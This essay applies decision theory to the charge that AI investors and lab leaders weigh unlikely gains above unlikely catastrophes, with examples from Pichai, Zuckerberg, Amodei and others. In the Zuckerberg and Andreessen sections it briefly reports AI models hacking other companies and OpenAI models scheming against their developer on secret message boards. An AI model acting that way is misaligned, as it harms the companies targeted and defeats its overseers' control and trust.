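# Unequal treatment of unlikely gains and unlikely catastrophes in arguments for building advanced AI

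## The charge of inconsistency and the terms it needs

Some people who fund or build advanced artificial intelligence defend the expense by pointing to an outcome they consider unlikely but enormously valuable, such as cures for most diseases or an economy many times the size of today's. Many AI researchers think the same technology could end very badly, in the worst case with human extinction, though they disagree about the odds. Critics argue that if a small chance of a vast gain is reason enough to build, then a comparable chance of a vast loss is reason enough to hesitate, and that anyone who acts on the gain but disregards the loss should explain why they treat the two differently.

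A reader of Not Boring, a newsletter about technology and business, made this accusation in response to a comparison between investment in AI and Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. The reader objected that the analogy "ignores the infinite downside scenario of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

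This accusation is easy to make but hard to prove, mostly because several quite different states of mind lead to the same decision. Decision theory, the study of how choices should follow from a person's beliefs and values, provides the tools for telling them apart.

### One project with two tails

Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 2% chance of bringing in $1 billion, but otherwise brings in nothing. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here 2% of $1 billion is $20 million, and subtracting the cost leaves $10 million. The project will probably fail, but on this measure it is still worth doing.

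If the project also has a 2% chance of losing 1,000, the sum becomes 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, even though the gain is as large and as likely as before. The loss reverses the decision despite being unlikely, but the original case for the project also depended on an unlikely outcome.

The upside tail of a choice consists of its unlikely, extremely good outcomes and their probabilities, and the downside tail consists of its unlikely, extremely bad outcomes and their probabilities. In both tails, how likely an outcome is and how good or bad it would be are separate quantities. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish likelihood from severity for AI and observe that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, although an improbable event can be just as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough.

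Expected value has a weakness: it treats every unit of money alike, whoever holds it. Expected utility is the same sum taken over how much the outcomes matter to the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the theory into a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, a probability function, which gives each event a number between 0 and 1, and a rule for combining them:

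EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here each x is an outcome, p is its probability and u(x) is its utility. Suppose the chooser's whole fortune is 1,010 and the utility of a fortune is its square root, so that each extra unit matters a little less than the one before. After paying 10 for the project, she has 1,000. Winning another 1,000 would raise her utility from about 31.6 to 44.7, a gain of 13.1, while losing the 1,000 she has would lower it from 31.6 to zero. The loss is about 2.4 times as large as the gain in utility, though the two are equal in money. Diminishing marginal utility, the most familiar reason for treating equal sums unequally, therefore makes the loss count for more, and an actor who wants to count it for less needs some other reason.

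### The charge as an argument

Laid out in steps, the charge of inconsistency runs as follows.

1. The actor's case for going ahead rests on a small chance of a huge gain.
2. The actor accepts, or cannot exclude, a comparable chance of a comparable loss.
3. The actor gives that loss less weight than the gain.
4. No relevant difference between the gain and the loss justifies this.

If all four hold, the actor counts one tail and discounts the other with no good reason.

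The charge of inconsistency applies only to people whose case rests on an unlikely gain, which excludes a good many people. A company that expects healthy profits from selling software does not need the 2%. If a project still looks worthwhile when the unlikely gains are left out of the calculation, its backers are not relying on a long shot. They are then not guilty of this inconsistency, though their attitude to catastrophe may be wrong in other ways.

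"Cannot exclude" is weaker than the argument needs. Someone who merely admits that catastrophe is possible might have one in a billion in mind, while the argument needs them to accept a chance comparable with that of the gain, such as 2%. It doesn't help to reply that nobody has proper figures. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, points out that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities taken from expert judgement, and must do so when they cannot avoid a choice. That seems right, and it holds for the upside as well, since the chance that AI will cure cancer also has to be estimated without trials.

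The trickiest premise concerns relevant differences. Suppose an actor maintains that a catastrophe which follows from an honest attempt to help humanity is a different and less terrible outcome than one which follows from negligence. If outcomes are described that way, the lower weight becomes part of the utilities, and the actor's calculation is consistent. Steele and Stefánsson discuss this move in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), where they explain that any apparently irrational preference can be made to fit expected utility theory under a suitable description of the options. One response they describe is to restrict which differences between outcomes a person may reasonably care about. But then whether a difference is relevant becomes a question of ethics or fact, which a critic cannot settle by checking the actor's arithmetic.

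### Three patterns that look alike

An actor might consider the version of the project worth −10 and fund it anyway. An observer couldn't tell from this decision alone whether the actor doesn't believe in the catastrophe, gives it too little weight, or judges that the gain outweighs it. Each of these amounts to changing a different number in the example.

| Pattern | What the actor thinks | What would make the project worth its cost |
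|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Catastrophe is too unlikely to matter | The chance of the loss is below 1% |
| Underweighting | The loss is as likely and as large as the gain, but counts for less | The loss counts at less than half its full value |
| Outweighing | The loss counts in full, and the gain is bigger | The gain is above 1,500 |

It is not inconsistent to expect an gain while disbelieving in a catastrophe. In 2008, as Leben recounts in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the chemist Otto Rössler sued CERN, the European physics laboratory, arguing that its new particle collider might create a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely. They looked forward to finding the Higgs boson and did not give the black hole equal attention, and it would be silly to call them inconsistent for that. Steele and Stefánsson describe standard decision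 theory as a minimal account of rationality. It concerns how a person's beliefs, values and choices fit together, and leaves aside whether the beliefs are reasonable.

They may well not be. Disbelief in a catastrophe is convenient for anyone who stands to profit from the project, and there are ways to look for the influence of that convenience. Leonard Savage, who published the best-known axioms for choice under uncertainty in 1954, included one on which the size of a prize must not affect a person's judgement of which event is more likely. Someone who would rather stake a prize of 100 on rain than on snow should also rather stake a prize of a million on rain. Savage was writing about bets, but the idea carries over. If a man's estimate of AI catastrophe falls after he buys into an AI company, and he has seen no new evidence, then his stake has moved a number that only evidence should move.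 (He may have learned something on the inside, of course, so the fall alone proves little.)

Uneven standards of evidence are another sign of bias. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues for dismissing low-confidence long-range forecasts, and uses this standard against predictions of catastrophe. The standard may be sensible, but it would also rule out most long-range predictions of abundance. Someone who applies it only to predictions of catastrophe has a biased belief, even if every later step of their reasoning is sound.

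Outweighing is also consistent, though the person doing it can miscalculate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) challenges one such calculation, the argument by some technologists that humanity loses access to another galaxy with each year of delay. The paper replies that humanity could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct, so anyone who cares about stakes on that scale should first reduce the risk to a negligible level. This looks like a strong objection to the arithmetic, provided that delay lowers the risk. It does not show that someone who has counted both outcomes and reached a different total is being inconsistent.

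Underweighting is the pattern that the charge of inconsistency correctly describes. This actor grants that the loss is as likely and as large as the gain, but gives it less than half the weight. He argued for the project by multiplying probability by value, but he doesn't apply the same method to the danger. Unless he can name a relevant difference between the two, his decision conflicts with his own method, and a critic can show this without defending any particular estimate of catastrophe. He could adopt a different decision rule that openly favours gains, though whether any such rule is defensible is disputed, and he could then no longer present his case as a plain calculation of expected value.

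### How small "small" is

Much of the confusion comes from the word "small", which people use for both a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10²⁰ chance. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes one in a million as a conservative line above which ordinary prudence applies. Jet engines fail roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots still rehearse engine failures they are unlikely to see. Lewis puts the rate of a "planet killer" asteroid collision between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers keep watch.

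The probabilities people quote for AI catastrophe are usually far above that line. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) is wary of calling the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero" because the word suggests "very small". He estimated the probability at about 10% over the next hundred years.

The charge of inconsistency requires the two tails to be comparable, and that depends on how probable the loss is. If the chance of losing 1,000 is one in a million, it takes 0.001 off the value of the project, and leaving it out is just rounding. A one-in-a-million loss would have to reach 10 million to cancel the original surplus of 10. Extinction may well be that much worse than any ordinary loss, but the critic then has to argue that it is.

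People can also make a risk look smaller by considering only a small part of it at a time. By Lewis's rough estimate, crossing a British road once without looking adds about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury, which sounds negligible, but doing it for a lifetime raises the risk by orders of magnitude. An AI developer could do much the same by comparing the benefits of the whole technology over several decades with the danger from its next model. A fair comparison counts the unlikely gains and the unlikely catastrophes from the same project over the same period.

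The charge of inconsistency also requires comparing the same kind of probability on each side. The chance that a catastrophe happens is different from the difference-making probability, the chance that one's own action changes the outcome, which is usually much lower. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* makes this point about people who work on AI safety. It applies equally to an investor who claims credit for curing a disease that another laboratory would have cured a year later.

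### The same charge against caution

The four premises can apply to more than enthusiasts. If "gain" and "loss" are swapped, they describe a person who would stop a project because of a small chance of disaster while ignoring a comparable chance of a great benefit. In the example, this person leaves out the 1,000 gain and values the project at −30. If the chance of the gain rises from 2% to 4%, the full sum becomes +10, but this person's estimate stays at −30.

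Kent (2000) raised this objection against his own reasoning in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, where he considered whether to require that the probability of a physics experiment destroying the world be far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He noted that arguments for so strict a limit count the harm of a catastrophe but leave out what people gain by taking the risk. An experiment might contribute unexpectedly to a discovery that saves a great many future lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. He added that one can equally imagine unforeseen harms, so the possible benefits offset the risk only for someone who thinks scientific progress has been good on balance and will continue to be.

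The reversed charge applies to some opponents of rapid AI development much more than to others. A post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author wants AI development to go much more slowly, plainly counts the gain. It dwells on the fact that about 150,000 people die every day and that sufficiently advanced technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a web page that argues against building superintelligence, also concedes that delay would cost lives, but then withdraws the concession on the ground that superintelligence would kill exactly the same people. This is disbelief again, this time in the gain. A reader may find it overconfident, but it is a prediction, and the way to dispute it is with evidence about what would happen.

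*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* makes a different complaint. It rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that the future could hold far more than 10²³ human lives, so that even a minuscule cut in the probability of extinction is worth more than saving billions of people through faster technology. Bostrom did include those billions of lives in his calculation, but a larger number outweighed them. The disagreement is about whether that larger number belongs in the calculation, so the charge of inconsistency does not apply.

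### Evidence against a particular actor

To show that someone underweights catastrophe, a critic needs that person's own estimates, or at least ranges, for both the unlikely gain and the unlikely catastrophe, made at about the same time. The critic's own estimate of catastrophe isn't enough, because an actor who disagrees with it is at most mistaken, not inconsistent. From the actor's estimates, the critic can infer how much weight the actor gives the loss. An actor who accepts a 2% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 2% chance of losing 1,000, reckons by expected value and still gives up the 10 must be counting the loss at less than half its full value.

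Someone's responses to a pair of offers would be better evidence. Suppose one offer gives a 2% chance of gaining 1,000, the other removes a 2% chance of losing 1,000, and each costs 10. Both have an expected value of 20 before the cost. Someone who accepts the gamble but refuses the safety measure, with no doubt that the measure works, shows about as clearly as behaviour can that they underweight the unlikely loss relative to the unlikely gain. Real cases are less clear, since a company may reasonably doubt that a given measure would remove the risk.

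The reasons people give are worth testing in the same way, by applying them to the opposite tail. Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* applies this test to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to compel an absurd choice. Speyer observes that the logic is the same whether the stranger asking for money threatens a disaster or promises a utopia. An actor who dismisses catastrophe as speculation should expect the same objection to the payoff.

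An author's silence about catastrophe is poor evidence of inconsistency. A pitch to investors may leave out extinction because pitches generally do, and the same person may discuss it at length elsewhere. Packy McCormick's *Infinity Missions: From Pascal's Wager to Digital Gods* (2024), an essay in Not Boring, states its rule in both directions, holding that any finite sacrifice is worth making for a tiny chance at infinite upside "or to avoid infinite downside". A critic would have to show that McCormick applies this rule unevenly, and a paragraph about gains is not enough to show that. Similarly, a company is not inconsistent just because one executive talks about cures and another about extinction, unless its decisions follow only the executive who talks about cures.

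## How investors and large companies argue from unlikely but very large gains

Venture capitalists expect most of the young companies they invest in to fail, so their case for AI should be the most likely to rest on a small chance of a huge gain. The companies that pay for most of the data centres spend far more than venture funds, but their executives rarely describe AI as a long shot. Most say the gain is likely or already arriving, and several argue mainly from the fear of losing to a competitor.

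### The arithmetic of a venture fund

A fund that buys equal stakes in 100 companies triples its money if one returns 300 times its cost and the other 99 return nothing. The fund's result depends almost entirely on how much the winner returns. If the winner returned only 90 times its cost, the fund would lose a tenth of its money, and it would still make a loss if five of the other companies paid back what they cost.

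No fund can guarantee exactly one winner. If each company has an independent 1% chance of returning 300 times its cost, the fund still triples its money on average, but it has about a 37% chance of picking no winner and losing everything.

Real venture returns also come mostly from the most successful investments, though less dramatically. In October 2024, Brad Gerstner, founder of the investment firm Altimeter, quoted the venture capitalist Fred Wilson's rule of thumb on the technology investing podcast BG2: a third of companies fail, a third do poorly, and a third return five to ten times their cost. If the middle third return half their cost, a fund that follows this rule makes between 1.8 and 3.5 times its money, and more than nine-tenths of the proceeds come from the best third of its companies. Gerstner also said that, according to StepStone, a firm that invests in private funds, the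 very best venture funds make about 4.5 times their money. Another investor on the programme said that a fund needs outliers even to reach the top quarter.

A bigger fund needs a bigger winner. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, Gerstner's co-host, recalled congratulating a private equity firm that had made about $1 billion when Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick. His host replied that the fund was $4 billion, so the deal had returned only about a quarter of it. As funds grow, their managers have to believe in larger outcomes, and AI companies are candidates for those outcomes. The investor Michael Downing told another podcast, This Week in Startups (2026), that the top 1% or 5% of companies are probably underpriced because the opportunity is so large. George and Clark (2026), in *Why $1B Exits are Dead*, likewise suggest that AI companies may end up much larger than most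 investors expect. If AI doubles the value of the winner in the fund of 100, the fund can pay twice as much for every company, including the 99 failures, and still triple its money.

This argument openly relies on an unlikely but very large gain, and so fits the first premise of the charge. But the unlikely event is that a given start-up will win. An investor can give each company a 1% chance and still think that AI as a whole is almost sure to pay off. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), seems to be such an investor. He said on The a16z Show that there are "no dark GPUs", meaning that there is demand behind every dollar spent on AI chips. The phrase recalls the unused "dark fibre" of the 1990s telecoms boom. By 2001, companies were using only 5% of the fibre-optic capacity they had installed, according to *AI Capex Arms Race*, a 2026 essay on the finances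 of AI.

Venture investors also cannot lose more than they put in, because limited liability shields them from whatever else the company does. That makes it reasonable to ignore how badly a start-up might fail and consider only how well it might succeed. The habit becomes dangerous when investors apply it to a technology that might kill people, because their calculation leaves out those deaths. Investors can also survive ninety-nine failed companies because the hundredth pays for them, whereas nothing would make up for an extinction.

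### AI spending as a Pascal's wager

On the same episode of BG2, Gerstner said he found Pascal's wager a good way to frame the largest technology companies' spending. He asked what else these companies would do with their money if the upside of AI is infinite, or at least enormous, and every competitor is pursuing it. He and Gurley had discussed share buybacks and dividends as the alternatives.

In Gerstner's version of the wager, a person who doesn't believe in a God who exists suffers "a really bad outcome". The AI equivalent is a company that doesn't spend and gets left behind. The terrible loss therefore falls on those who don't build, and his version leaves out the possibility that building AI causes a catastrophe.

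Gurley objected on financial grounds, saying that if everyone is thinking this way, "that's exactly how you would go over the top". Gerstner agreed that there was a "non-zero probability" that some companies would see no return, and compared it with the non-zero probability Elon Musk gives to AI turning out badly for humanity. He then described the financial dangers in some detail, including a glut of capacity and the possibility that companies could have paid less for the same technology by waiting, but he gave no weight to the danger to humanity.

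This statement comes closest of the investor statements here to fitting the charge of inconsistency. Gerstner multiplies a vast gain by a chance he doesn't specify, and he mentions catastrophe only in passing. Still, "non-zero" commits him to very little, and he was explaining what he would do if he ran one of these companies. A single company can argue that its own spending determines its profits but barely changes the chance of a catastrophe, because its rivals would build anyway. That argument is a serious one for a small company, but it is weaker for four companies that together do a large share of the building, and weaker still for an executive who says his own company's pace will help decide how AI turns out.

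Gerstner also relayed a calculation from Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, that looks extravagant but doesn't rely on an outcome Son thought unlikely. Son considered $9 trillion of total investment reasonable because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would replace at least 5% of the world's workforce. That share of the workforce costs about $9 trillion a year, so the investment would pay for itself in a year. Son presented 5% as the lowest estimate he had seen, though he may be badly wrong about that. Gurley commented that the key mathematics behind the $9 trillion was that it was bigger than any number anyone else had mentioned.

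### Overbuilding against underbuilding

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, gave the best-known defence of a large company's AI spending. In Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked whether the industry might soon have built too much. Pichai answered that for Google, "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". If Google overbuilt, he said, it could use the extra capacity elsewhere, whereas failing to be at the front would do it far more harm.

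Pichai was comparing two business losses. Suppose demand for AI turns out to be high with probability p. A company that has built too little then loses U, while a company that has built too much loses O if demand turns out to be low. Building is the better choice when

p × U > (1 − p) × O

If U is ten times O, this holds whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Pichai's comparison could therefore justify building even if high demand were unlikely. But he did not call it unlikely or give a probability, and on the same call he said he saw a big opportunity in the longer term and that customers were already finding uses for the technology. The inequality also has no term for a catastrophe, because U and O are both losses to Alphabet's business.

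Overbuilding would also hurt Alphabet more now than it would have then. In the quarter Pichai was discussing, the company put $13 billion into capital expenditure (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) and still had $13.5 billion of free cash flow. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) records that in the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. It had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, so only part of an overbuilt system would stay useful for decades.

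The harm from overbuilding also depends on the company. *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying in February 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and received only $800 billion. Pichai, by contrast, was speaking for a firm with $101 billion in cash and securities.

Pichai's more recent statements rely even less on an unlikely gain and more on demand the company thinks it already has. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, held in February 2026, he said he expected demand to exceed Google's capacity all year, and the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, described a framework for estimating the return on each proposed investment. In July, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year.

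Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, came closer to the first premise in September 2025. He told the journalist Alex Heath that an AI bubble was "quite possible" and that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was "higher on the other side", as Molla reports in *Zuckerberg*. Fortune (2025) quotes his explanation, which starts with the case where a company builds too slowly "and superintelligence is possible". If O is $200 billion and p is 50%, being late has to cost Meta more than $200 billion to justify the spending. If p is 10%, it has to cost more than $1.8 trillion. Zuckerberg didn't say which probability he had in mind, so the spending he defends could be either a long shot or a fairly ordinary investment.

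Zuckerberg has since removed the ambiguity. In a July 2026 opinion piece, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes, he wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". Critics could have accused him a year earlier of gambling on a remote possibility, but that accusation doesn't fit his argument now that he treats superintelligence as inevitable.

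Amazon and Microsoft also say the demand already exists. Fitzgerald reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" in October 2026 and forecast that the company's cloud business could reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue within five to ten years. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts the same week that demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald puts the planned capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026 and thinks it will probably total a trillion dollars in 2027. Their combined free cash flow fell by 70%, to $62 billion, over the twelve months to September.

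*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, argues that competition explains much of the hurry to build. It describes an imaginary company that has no rivals and knows AI will be as transformational as the internet. That company would build slowly, because it could wait for some revenue and improve its designs before building more. Real cloud companies build faster because each has to match the others and defend its existing business. If this is right, they build because they are confident in AI, but rivalry is why they are building so much now. Neither reason requires the gain to be unlikely.

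One could still defend the first premise by ignoring what executives say and looking at how much revenue their spending would need to break even. *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a calculation by the consultancy Bain that AI spending would require $2 trillion of revenue to break even, while the most aggressive adoption scenario would produce $1.2 trillion. If those figures are right, companies are relying on an outcome better than the most optimistic forecasts, whether or not they admit it. But the figures date from early 2026 or before. Since then, planned spending has risen, and in the third quarter Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Microsoft's Azure revenue grew by 48%. Even if Bain is right, the executives may be overconfident rather than inconsistent.

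### What the same people say about catastrophe

None of these speakers attaches a number to the gain, and few of them call it unlikely. Their statements about catastrophe vary much more.

| Speaker | The gain | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Pichai | Demand exceeds capacity | Underlying risk "pretty high", but he expects people to deal with it |
| Zuckerberg | "Possible" in 2025, taken for granted in 2026 | AI could put humanity in peril; concentrated power worries him more |
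| Jassy | Forecasts a trillion-dollar cloud business | Not discussed in his remarks on spending |
| Hood | Demand exceeds supply | Not discussed in her remarks on spending |
| Gerstner | Possibly infinite, at an unstated chance | "Non-zero" |
| Downing | The top 1–5% of companies are probably underpriced | Not discussed in his remarks on prices |

Jassy and Hood were answering financial analysts, so their silence proves little. Fitzgerald, who tracks mentions of superintelligence, found none in Amazon's or Google's October 2026 results. When an analyst asked Pichai in February what kept him up at night about Google, he named computing capacity and the shortages of power, land and supplies that limit it. Elsewhere at Microsoft, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned of the danger in 2023 by signing the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics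 and nuclear war.

In June 2025 Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk of catastrophe was pretty high, but that he was optimistic because people would unite against the danger if it became serious enough. On this view, the final probability is low because the initial danger is high enough to provoke a response. His doubt that a catastrophe will happen therefore depends on clear warnings, enough time to act on them, and people who do act, presumably including those at Alphabet.

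Zuckerberg has written about the subject at much greater length. In July 2025 he said that Meta would need to be careful about which models it made freely available because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be careful*). In August 2026 he published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay with separate sections on existential risk and on keeping control of superintelligence. He accepts that AI might at worst endanger humanity. He proposes a balance of power as the remedy, in which many superintelligent agents serve different people and check one another, so that no single system can dominate.

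He also describes how this could fail. An AI system that improves itself might use a fraction of the world's computing power so efficiently that it outmatched everyone else combined. He argues that a laboratory that refuses to let its AI improve itself will fall behind, so Meta and others must build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. He claims, then, that building faster makes catastrophe less likely. If he is right, the same spending increases the gain and reduces the danger, so he does not have to weigh one against the other.

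One of Zuckerberg's supporting arguments is poor. He reasons that billions of people will adopt AI agents only if they trust them, so once billions have adopted them, developers will have solved the problem of making AI follow people's interests. People can tell whether an agent handles their affairs well, but they cannot infer from this how a self-improving system would behave once nobody could check it, and Zuckerberg says that such a system would be pursuing its own goals.

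Critics dispute Mark Zuckerberg's claim that concentration is the biggest AI risk. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something exponentially smarter. It also notes that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. The technology newsletter Platformer complained that Zuckerberg had turned a question about controlling AI systems into one about who gets to own them. But Zuckerberg had told Axios (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing. He may have given both dangers full weight and still ranked centralisation higher.

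His writing on biological weapons is the best evidence that he treats gains and losses unequally. He says that there are few precedents to show how likely AI is to help someone make one, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. Superintelligence has no precedent either, yet in 2025 he was prepared to risk wasting hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing it. He explains the difference by saying that people have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades and have rarely done much harm with them. He also supports some precautions now, such as controls on dangerous materials. A critic could fairly reply that the past record predates the technology he is building.

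Some investors reject catastrophic risk outright. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that evolution gave living things a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. He also complained that those who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. Since he expects enormous benefits and sees no comparable danger, neither the first premise nor the second applies to him. Later events have weakened one part of his position. AI models have broken into other companies' systems, and Platformer reports that OpenAI's models schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. These incidents come nowhere near extinction, but they show that software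 without a survival instinct can act against its owners' wishes.

Other investors put money into AI while warning about it. Ian Hogarth, who has backed dozens of AI start-ups, argued in the *Financial Times* in 2023 that companies should slow the race towards "God-like AI". Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Tallinn values Anthropic's attention to safety but has been openly uneasy about the company because it adds another competitor to the race. He seems to take the risk of catastrophe seriously, though he could be wrong about whether his investment has reduced it.

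## What AI developers and researchers say about both the best and the worst outcomes

AI researchers and the heads of the leading laboratories have talked about extinction for years, often alongside the prospect of curing most diseases. Most of them accept that catastrophe is a real possibility, which is one premise of the charge of unequal treatment. The other premise is that the enormous gain is unlikely, but they usually think it is likely.

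### A survey that asked about both tails

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. Grace and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

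About 68% of the respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey's finding that 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. That share rose to as much as 51% under other wordings of the question.

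Based on these answers, disbelief seems fairly uncommon among researchers, but only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The answers also predate the AI agents of 2026.

The survey is less useful for assessing the third premise, the weight a person gives to the loss, because one person might find a 5% chance of extinction tolerable and another might find it appalling. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from people who think both extreme outcomes are possible but weigh them differently.

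### What the heads of the laboratories have said

In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" was 10% to 25%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's estimate was broader because it included misuse by people and states, and his wording covers catastrophes that would not kill everyone. He also pointed out that this left a 75% to 90% chance of things going well, in which case he expected them to go very well. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

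In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience of investors in January 2023 that the best case for AI was so good that he found it hard to imagine, and that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". He had written in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that because the upside was so great, stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable, so society and developers had to work out how to get it right.

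Of the developers' arguments, this comes closest to the one that critics attack, since it relies mostly on the size of the gain and gives neither outcome a probability. The comparison with stopping forever is odd too, because few of OpenAI's critics need to defend that. A delay of several years would also reduce the danger if people used the time well, and would preserve most of a very long-lasting gain.

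Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade. That July he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had no figure for the chance of catastrophe, because a figure would imply a precision that nobody has, but that the risk was certainly not zero and probably not negligible. He responded to this uncertainty with cautious optimism. In a 2011 interview, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

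Hassabis is right that estimates of extinction risk are imprecise, but he was willing to give a rough date for the end of disease, so one could accuse him of applying an uneven standard of evidence. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a partial defence because it gives him a record of scientific success to extrapolate from, while nobody has a comparable record for extinction.

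In March 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% or 20%, and said that the positive scenario probably outweighed the negative one. Scher and colleagues also report his view that the race to superintelligence would happen without him. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it weren't. That curiosity may well explain his own choice, but it doesn't justify putting everyone else at risk.

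| Leader | The gain | Catastrophe | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years | 10–25%, for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Outweighing, with a claim to be lowering the risk |
| Altman | Almost too good to imagine | No figure in these statements | Probably outweighing |
| Hassabis | Perhaps an end to disease within a decade | Not zero, probably not negligible | Unclear without a figure |
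| Musk | The likelier outcome | 10–20%, for the end of humanity | Outweighing |

Nobody in the table dismisses catastrophe. Amodei and Musk expect the gain and consider catastrophe unlikely, so the charge of treating two unlikely outcomes unequally doesn't apply to them as it stands. A critic can still ask whether they give full weight to the possible loss.

Suppose that building AI leads to a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise to the gain. Let G be the size of the gain and L the size of the loss, both measured against a world that never builds advanced AI. By expected value, building is better when

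(1 − q) × G > q × L

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, building is the worse choice only when the loss is more than nine times as large as the gain. At 25%, the threshold falls to three times. Someone who accepted Amodei's figures, thought the catastrophe was twenty times as bad as the gain was good, and built anyway would be underweighting the loss, provided that the alternative really was a world without advanced AI.

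Amodei (2026) doesn't accept that proviso. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that good choices can make it very small. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He also thinks that if companies like his stopped, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. On his view, we should compare the risk with Anthropic to the risk without it. If Anthropic lowers the risk and the gains arrive either way, the company should continue however large L is.

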